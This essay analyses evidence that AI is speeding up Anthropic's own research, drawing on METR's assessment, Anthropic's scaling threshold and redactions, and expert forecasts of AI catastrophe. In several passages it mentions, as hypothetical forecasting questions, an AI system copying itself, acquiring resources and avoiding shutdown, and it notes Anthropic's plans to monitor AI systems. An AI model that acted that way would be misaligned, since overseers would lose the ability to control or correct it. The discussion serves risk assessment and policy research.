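By the summer, Anthropic's safety policy covered the acceleration of AI research as well as its full automation. According to the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the policy's capability threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of progress doubles, so that Anthropic advances as far in one year as it would in two at the baseline rate.

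For the doubling to count, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects this doubling.

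In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating.

According to Zinner, METR calculated from a private version of the report that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. The public report's phrase "by less than a factor of 2" was accurate but did not show how close the figure was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, and fast progress is dangerous mainly because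 of the models it leads to.

### What METR found in November

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of a much longer investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

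METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that this estimate was uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of data and method gave different figures:

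| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR's estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Full range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |

The second row comes from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and the third and fourth come from Bot Mutiny's account. All the estimates are above 1, so the case for some acceleration is stronger than the case for a doubling.

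METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would significantly slow further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### Estimating a change of slope

To estimate an acceleration, an analyst can fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it. The slope of each line is the number of points gained per year, and

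acceleration = slope after the date / slope before the date.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's score rose by 10 points a year before the date and by 20 points a year afterwards, which is an acceleration of 2. The developer tests a new model every three months, and each score is typically off by about 2 points. After six months, the 95% interval for the new slope runs from about 9 to 31 points a year, which includes the old slope of 10. After a year, it runs from 15 to 25. A developer that waits for clear evidence will therefore learn about the acceleration more than six months after it began.

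The newest models have the most influence on the new slope because they are at the end of the line. In the example, if the last of the five models tested in the first year scores 3 points too high, the estimated slope rises by 2.4 points a year and the acceleration becomes 2.24. The same error in the middle model would not change the slope. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the newest models in METR's study were three that Anthropic had not released, which finished training between July and October. METR says its figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because it added recent internal models. These models provide the most relevant evidence about Anthropic's current pace, but outsiders can't test them.

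A one-off improvement can also look like a lasting change of slope. In the example, a sudden gain of 10 points followed by growth at the old rate would put the score 20 points higher after a year, the same as if the slope had doubled. After two years, the two scores would differ by 10 points. Epoch AI had a similar difficulty when it asked whether AI progress in general had accelerated. On three measures, the best fit was separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and other models. The line for reasoning models started with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast. But other curves also fitted individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. A fourth measure showed no acceleration.

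### Why the baseline matters

The same recent progress can look like a doubling of the earlier pace or a modest speedup, depending on the period used for comparison. If the earlier slope in the invented example were 13 points a year instead of 10, the acceleration would fall from 2 to about 1.5.

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in 2023–2025. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, mention the related possibility that Anthropic understated its earlier progress. Either would make the recent increase look larger than it was. METR gets 1.9 for Anthropic alone and 1.4 for all developers together, which gives some reason to take this seriously. If the recent slope is right, the baseline would have to be about 26% too low to explain the difference. METR also considers another explanation, that Anthropic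 tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained progress made without much help from AI, so a slow baseline is even less suitable. A developer could double its average pace and still be well below twice its fastest pace. The period METR used also includes the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, so the "before" line may itself contain a jump.

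AECI focuses on tasks that are easy to check, so it may also overstate progress on other work. However, METR says AECI's growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

### Why the cause is harder to establish

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its public argument relies partly on ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. As 80,000 Hours summarises the argument, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but they don't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and that AI has mattered more since.

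An argument by elimination can fail if it overlooks an alternative explanation. Many things changed at Anthropic in the same year, and there is no otherwise identical company that didn't use AI to compare it with. A breakthrough in training methods could speed up progress for a year and also produce better coding models, which staff would then use more. AI use and progress would rise together even if the breakthrough had caused most of both increases.

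Anthropic would learn more from an experiment than from a longer record of scores. The usual method is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and compare how long they take. METR has run such trials with software developers, but it said in a February 2026 progress report that the method is now unreliable because some developers declined to take part or to include certain work. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggested. Even a perfect trial would measure only the speed of individual tasks, so Anthropic would still have to work out how much completing tasks faster speeds up its research as a whole.

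The meaning of "80%" also affects the comparison with Anthropic's own statements. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace includes every cause of the speed-up. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, it added 0.72, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old one. The speed-up from AI is then 1.9 divided by 1.18, or about 1.6, which is less than twofold. If METR's central figures are right, the system card's conclusion could still have been correct in October.

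### Staff estimates as evidence

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects on their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That is twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity is not the same as the speed of the whole company.

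A twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains how in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and researchers find better algorithms. If each contributed half of the old pace and only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to triple to double the total pace, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of two to three for algorithmic progress. Finding better algorithms requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. A faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra estimates that the productivity gain needed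 by now may be about tenfold.

The same reasoning can convert claims about labour into an overall acceleration. With half of the old pace coming from algorithms, and ignoring the exhaustion of easy ideas,

overall acceleration = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(gain in labour productivity).

| Estimate of the gain in labour productivity | Gain | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from the amount of code | 2 | 1.2 |
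| Productivity claim for Claude Mythos | 4 | 1.5 |
| Staff reports with Mythos 5 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Staff reports in October | 12 | 2.2 |

The results depend heavily on the assumption that progress grows with the square root of labour. If experiments matter more than labour, so that progress grows with labour to the power of 0.3, the twelvefold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.6. Cotra finds it striking that the staff's twelvefold figure is close to the tenfold gain she calculated. The match supports the polls only modestly, because her figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

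The first row comes from Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who used records of code instead of opinions. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and concise as the old. Under that assumption, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, although some of his colleagues disagree.

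A simple model shows how much depends on that assumption. If code has a weight of one-third in research and everything else has two-thirds, eight times as much code doubles research output, because the cube root of eight is two. If half of the new code is padding, useful code increases only fourfold and output rises to about 1.6 times its original level.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the claimed fourfold productivity gain from Mythos as equivalent to staff doing everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, and considers that very unlikely. Someone who finishes a coding task in a quarter of the time may report a fourfold gain overall without considering their other work.

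METR (2026) treats surveys as a flawed but useful addition to other evidence. They are cheap and can address questions that researchers could not otherwise study, but respondents struggle with complicated questions about quantities. METR therefore asked separately about speed and about the value of the work produced in its own survey of AI use. Surveys might be more useful for tracking change than for measuring its size. If the same people answer the same question every quarter and exaggerate by the same factor each time, the trend is still informative. The rise from six to twelve at Anthropic would be stronger evidence if the polls had been run that way.

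### Earlier expectations

METR's result surprised many specialists. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR now considers 1.3 times the low end of the range that would be unsurprising. Zvi also places the finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

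The forecasters made the same kind of error as those who underestimated how quickly benchmark scores would rise. AECI is calculated from benchmark scores, so the lower forecasts could still prove more accurate for parts of research that benchmarks do not measure.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. But her calculation also shows that, because ideas become harder to find, AI has to make researchers more and more productive just to keep progress at its new pace. Progress will speed up further only if the gains from each new model outpace the growing difficulty of the work. One year of data is too little to show that they will, especially because the trend depends heavily on the newest models.

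METR's finding on bottlenecks leaves the faster forecast possible but does not make it the most likely one. In METR's interviews, staff said that research had accelerated mainly because AI assisted people, not because it worked alone, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. If people still choose the experiments and check the results, their time may limit how fast research moves as everything else speeds up.

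### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Within a week of METR's study, Anthropic had changed its official answer. The positions over the autumn were:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | No sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI |
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Progress is about twice as fast as before |
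| 6 November | Cotra | The threshold appears to have been crossed already |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on what it expects |

Cotra argues that the policy's two main conditions, as she reads them, are met because METR found a doubling and attributed most of it to AI. An opponent could reply that the estimated ratio of 1.9 is below 2, that the baseline may have been slow, and that the policy requires a comparison with Anthropic's fastest earlier progress rather than its average. The first reply is weak. If we treat METR's interval as a probability range for the true ratio and assume that its upper half is lognormal, there is about a 40% chance that the ratio is above 2. The objections about the baseline are stronger,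 and measuring recent models more precisely would not resolve them.

Zinner argues that the last two rows of the table can both be true, although they look contradictory. The system card is about one model, while the prospectus is about the company's future progress. Anthropic says it based its determination on expected models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, and it makes sense because benchmark scores reflect research that has already happened, so a company that waits for them to confirm a doubling will act late. Anthropic acknowledged in the 2 November amendment that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.

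The determination is therefore a forecast, but it is incomplete because the prospectus does not identify the future models. The prospectus also gives no size or date for the expected acceleration, so nobody can later check whether Anthropic was well calibrated.

A lower trigger would also have dealt with the delay. Suppose a developer can measure acceleration about as precisely as METR did and wants no more than a 10% chance of missing a true doubling. Under the same lognormal assumption, it has to act when its estimate reaches about 1.55. The estimate in the Opus 5.5 card, at least 1.5, was already close to that level in September.

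Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded to METR on 5 November that he shared many of its conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. Five days later, the prospectus gave the conclusion without that analysis. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

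Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development activity, use AI to monitor both people and AI systems for suspicious behaviour, and systematically test whether models share their developers' aims. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

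On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the delay because they never saw the original schedule. It also objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. The prospectus gives the claim of a delay at least some support, because a false statement there would carry legal risk.

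### Redaction and dependence on access

Anthropic owns almost all the evidence about its pace. It gave METR unreleased models' benchmark scores, data on computing power and forecasts for a future model. In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published study, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and indicate which findings depended on the redacted information.

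Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish gave two reasons, commercial sensitivity and the danger of showing rivals how to go faster, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The second reason has some merit, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could worsen the problem METR was investigating. But withholding that information also helps Anthropic compete, and an outsider can't tell how much of the evidence was removed for each reason.

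The redactions matter most for judging what caused the acceleration. Readers can see the AECI estimate and dispute its baseline, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement about the cause, which is where that judgement is least certain. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, although it gets free use of the company's models. It depends on Anthropic mainly for access. Anthropic chose what to provide, withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews. The two employees who worked most closely with METR also collected and analyzed data for the study. METR believes they are Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject, so they are the most useful people to have helping,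 but their mistakes are also the hardest for an outsider to correct. An evaluator that wants to be invited back also has a reason to avoid a serious dispute with the company, though METR's criticism of the February report suggests that this has not stopped it from speaking out.

It is hard to say whether Anthropic would be tempted to overstate or understate its progress. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public during the study, and investors may welcome fast progress, but crossing the threshold brings new obligations and unwelcome attention.

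This kind of access still gives the public more than a company's word. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so a reviewer could check whether the redactions changed the overall picture. The same arrangement let METR point out that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration.

Zvi supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the full evidence. Less drastically, Anthropic could give its forecasts, with numbers and dates, to METR or a regulator and publish them a year later. By then the forecasts would be much less useful to rivals, and outsiders could compare them with what happened.

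## Asking panels directly for the probability of catastrophe

Some researchers have asked panels how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe by any route, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of research and the biology and cyber models each cover one kind of attack. Panellists must identify and weigh the routes themselves, because nobody has built a risk model that covers them all. FRI has asked forecasters versions of this question since 2022. In two studies from 2024, it also measured how much a particular event, such as an alarming evaluation result, would change their answers.

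### Two groups that could not persuade each other

Experts in FRI's 2022 tournament thought AI far more dangerous than superforecasters did, and neither group changed the other's views much. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried again with fewer people and more time in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. For eight weeks in spring 2023, the groups read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

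Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little to even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

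Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for events that might close the gap. Participants proposed questions, most of which would resolve by 2030, and the researchers collected forecasts on the best 33. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability they would then give to catastrophe. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe that a "no" would imply.

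### What one evaluation result is worth

The score for each question is its value of information, the amount by which the answer would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty on average. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, a later benchmark that uses the same idea, write it as

value = H(p) − [ q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀) ]

Here p is the forecaster's present probability of catastrophe, q is the chance of a "yes", and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of catastrophe after a "yes" and a "no". H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0 at complete certainty:

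H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the catastrophe at 20%. She thinks it 35% likely that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happened, she would raise her forecast to 28%. If it did not, she would have to lower it to 15.7%, since 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. Her uncertainty is now H(20%) = 0.722. It would be 0.855 after a "yes" and 0.627 after a "no", so on average it would be

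0.35 × 0.855 + 0.65 × 0.627 = 0.707.

The expected reduction is 0.015. Learning whether the catastrophe will occur would remove the whole 0.722, so this question is worth about 2% as much as a perfect answer. A "yes" would leave Alice less certain than before because it would move her closer to 50%, but a "no" would reduce her uncertainty enough that the expected change is still a reduction.

A score of 2% was high in the study, close to the median for the questions that the concerned group found most useful. The measure is logarithmic because many forecasts were tiny, and Rosenberg and colleagues think that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

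### How little the best question explained

The answer to a question can inform two people without reducing their disagreement, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much closer two people's forecasts would be, on average, once they knew the answer. In their illustration, one person puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI set off an economic transformation by 2030, and less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about whether the transformation will happen, so their forecasts will nearly match once they know.

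None of the real questions came close to this. The best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could replicate on its own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer would narrow their disagreement by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

| | Chance of the finding | Catastrophe by 2100 if found | Catastrophe by 2100 if not found |
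|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |

The finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold but still leave the two medians 24 points apart. If METR found nothing, they would be about 23 points apart. The groups disagree much more about what the finding would mean than about how likely it is.

Part of this follows from arithmetic. Just as the biology panel's low baseline limited how likely an early match could be, a sceptic at 0.1% can't think a result more than 10% likely if it would take her to 1%. A person's possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must also average out to her present forecast. So if both sides think a result equally likely, they should expect the same gap in percentage points after learning whether it happened, as long as the concerned side remains higher in either case. In the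 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments. When they agree, neither side should expect those developments to settle the argument.

Individuals' own favourite questions were somewhat more informative. For half the concerned group, the best question was at least 5.3% as informative as a perfect answer, and for half the sceptics at least 9.5%. But the groups mostly favoured different questions. The concerned participants wanted to know about progress in making AI systems share human aims, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and displays of harmful power-seeking. Both groups also found it informative to learn whether people they respected had changed their minds. Several events prominent in public debate, including a rise in American economic growth above 4% and a government requirement to test models before release, had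 no informational value for the median member of either group.

Most participants seem to have treated the events as signs of what else was happening in the world, as some of the biology panel probably did. An event with a high score is therefore a good indicator, but it may be useless as a target for policy.

Over a longer period the groups were much closer. The concerned group put the chance of severe harm from AI in the next thousand years at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%, counting large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement about 2100 is therefore about timing, and a test result from the 2020s might do more to change it if it also showed how fast the later stages would go.

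### Interviewing people for better questions

The questions may have been poor. To find better ones for *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) held hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked them to describe a path to human extinction from AI by 2100 and name plausible events along it that would change their estimates of the risk. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters supplied the probabilities needed to score the questions.

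The best question asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. It was worth 6.3% of a perfect answer on average. The second-best question, worth 3.6%, asked whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites scored at most 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

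That is a real improvement, although it rests on forecasts from only eight people, and some of the forecasts took a minute or less. The eight were also relatively sceptical about AI risk, so the scores mainly show what would worry a sceptic. Mass death would worry them most, but once it has happened it is too late to warn a developer. The experts put more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether AI systems had the right aims, which testers can at least try to examine beforehand.

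Both studies also rely on people to predict their own changes of mind. Dai and colleagues tested a version of the method on actual changes. They gave eight AI models 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, and asked for a nearer event that would help predict each outcome. They then compared the market's price for the original question in the 24 hours before and after the nearer event resolved. Better models wrote more informative questions, but even the best only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. This check would be hard to run on catastrophe by 2100, because few people would tie up money in a bet for that long and a catastrophe might prevent the winners from collecting.

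### The panel of May and June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the survey wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June. It defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of the period. The experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

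The 2022 tournament used the same 10% threshold without a scenario. The table lists the 2022 medians, which Hadshar published with the institute, beside those from 2026.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts in 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts in 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
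| Superforecasters in 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

FRI describes the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is about 12. A likely reason is that the scenarios fix only what happens up to 2030. An AI system that is still just an assistant has little chance of killing 800 million people by then, but progress that starts slowly has another seventy years to catch up by 2100. In percentage points, the effect grows from 0.9 in 2030 to 4 in 2050 and 8 in 2100.

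The 2026 experts gave roughly the same estimates as the 2022 experts only when assuming rapid progress, an assumption the 2022 experts did not make. The 2022 figures come from 30 people and the panels differ, so this comparison doesn't establish that specialists have become less worried. Still, there is no sign here that four years of fast-rising test scores raised expert estimates of this particular catastrophe.

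FRI also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% probability by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. FRI calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent before taking the median, which avoids the problem with comparing medians in the biology survey. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Some respondents thought AI would play a part in nearly any future catastrophe. Others thought war, disease and other causes were large risks even without AI, so part of the disagreement is about which disasters to attribute to AI.

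### Why a new test score does not fit

Suppose a developer gets a striking result on a new evaluation and wants to update the panel's estimate. FRI asked about broad scenarios for the whole of AI, but the developer has a score on one test, so it still needs the probability of each scenario given that score.

With invented figures, and pretending that the two scenarios are the only possibilities, a forecaster who thinks rapid progress 20% likely would put a catastrophe by 2050 at

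0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 1% = 1.8%.

If the new score raises the chance of rapid progress to 40%, the estimate becomes 2.6%. A colleague who thinks the same score justifies only 25% would get 2.0%. The panel's answers don't show which of them is right, and the estimate will stay between 1% and 5% however alarming the test result is.

The calculation also assumes that the score matters only as a sign of general progress. That may be reasonable for a broad test of reasoning, but it is less reasonable for a test of whether a model can help someone cause an epidemic, since such a model could be dangerous even if AI otherwise advances slowly. FRI's biology panel avoided this problem by forecasting directly from named test results, but its forecasts applied only to those tests.

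### A survey with much higher numbers

A survey by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with three core authors from the University of Queensland, looks far more alarming. According to IDM (2026), an Australian trade publication, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. "Dangerous capabilities", one of the 24, stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed cost-effective countermeasures. FRI's median expert gave 1% for the same year under rapid progress. (IDM also reports a figure of 21.6% for dangerous capabilities, but that is the share of experts who named the category among their top three concerns. It is easily mistaken for a probability.)

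The surveys define "catastrophe" very differently. MIT's definition covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. FRI's requires at least 800 million deaths. An AI-assisted fraud wave that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would meet MIT's definition but not FRI's.

Another of FRI's questions allows a fairer comparison. The median expert on its panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert also gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it occurs, will happen by 2031. (FRI's wording leaves some doubt about whether this second estimate assumes that the event occurs.) Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, roughly in line with MIT's figures.

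Some tension remains, because MIT's experts gave more than 10% to each of 18 risks. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% or higher if those risks were independent, but it could be little more than 10% if they were largely different descriptions of the same few disasters. The categories plainly overlap, since a large cyber attack could come under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Some, such as inequality and environmental harm, also cover losses that build up gradually, while FRI asked about a single event.

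The way researchers combine answers could also produce a gap of this size, because a few very high answers pull the mean far above the median. FRI reports medians, but it is unclear from IDM's account whether MIT used means or medians.

Both groups of experts looked ahead to 2030, with MIT's answering in late 2025, about six months before FRI's. The MIT survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people rate each risk anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and revise their ratings. This method should not push estimates upwards. But the surveys' definitions differ so much that the results are not evidence that one panel is ten or a hundred times as pessimistic as the other, and testing that would require asking both panels the same question.

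### The objection that nobody has validated the method

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject any use in public policy of estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They set out their case in 2024 and reposted it more than two years later, with a new preface, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In the preface, they write that these estimates, unlike almost all other quantitative forecasts, "are not the result of a validated model or method".

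Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster cannot use past cases or theory to convince a sceptic of a probability of extinction from AI. Car insurers can estimate risk from accident records, but extinction from AI has no past cases. People have proposed the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory works for asteroid impacts because the physics is well understood, and there is no comparable theory of AI and society. That leaves subjective estimates, which they consider guesses that gain authority from being expressed as numbers.

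They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. If it bans the open release of powerful AI models because of a 10% risk of extinction, it must be able to explain the 10% to the companies and users affected by the ban. Panels do write down their reasons. FRI's experts argued, for instance, that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. That explains why the risk should be higher under rapid progress, but not why it should be 5% rather than 0.5%.

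Despite their objection, Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting of extinction risk as an academic activity and think it may help private decision-makers. Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel and considers it extremely valuable. The argument is also somewhat weaker for smaller, more familiar harms, because fraud losses have a long record and epidemics have a partial one.

Policy may also depend less on the exact probability than the dispute suggests. In 2022 both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various global risks, although their probabilities of extinction differed by a factor of eight. One sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. That argument works for deciding whether to spend more on safety research,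 but it is much less convincing for a costly ban, where someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% could reasonably choose differently.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes reporting two numbers instead of one. If a die has a star on one side and might have stars on three others, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which CSET calls belief, and could be as high as 4/6, which it calls plausibility. The gap between them shows how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. For AI catastrophe, the two numbers would probably be very far apart. A policymaker might find that frustrating, but it would be a more honest summary than a median of 5%.

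### What a good record on near-term questions proves

Nobody can validate a forecast of catastrophe directly, so one response is to test the forecasters' accuracy on other questions. Researchers score them on questions that resolve soon and give more weight to the estimates of those who do well.

The usual measure of forecasting skill is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is a poor guide to skill with rare events. The table shows how much a forecaster's expected score worsens when the stated probability is wrong, under the Brier score and under a logarithmic score.

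| Stated probability | True probability | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 0.01 | 0.029 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.020 |

The Brier score penalizes a tenfold error about a rare event less than a hundredth as much as a ten-point error in the middle of the scale, so a forecaster could rank first despite estimating small probabilities very badly. The logarithmic score penalizes the two errors by similar amounts, but detecting the error about rare events still takes many questions. If a forecaster gives 0.1% to events that really have a 1% chance, it takes about 300 independent questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them happen.

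Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens can hardly test these forecasts, just as quiet years can hardly test the epidemic forecasts. If it does happen, there may be nobody left to update their beliefs. If the century ends without one, someone who had thought the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% equally credible should raise their confidence in the sceptics only from 50% to about 56%.

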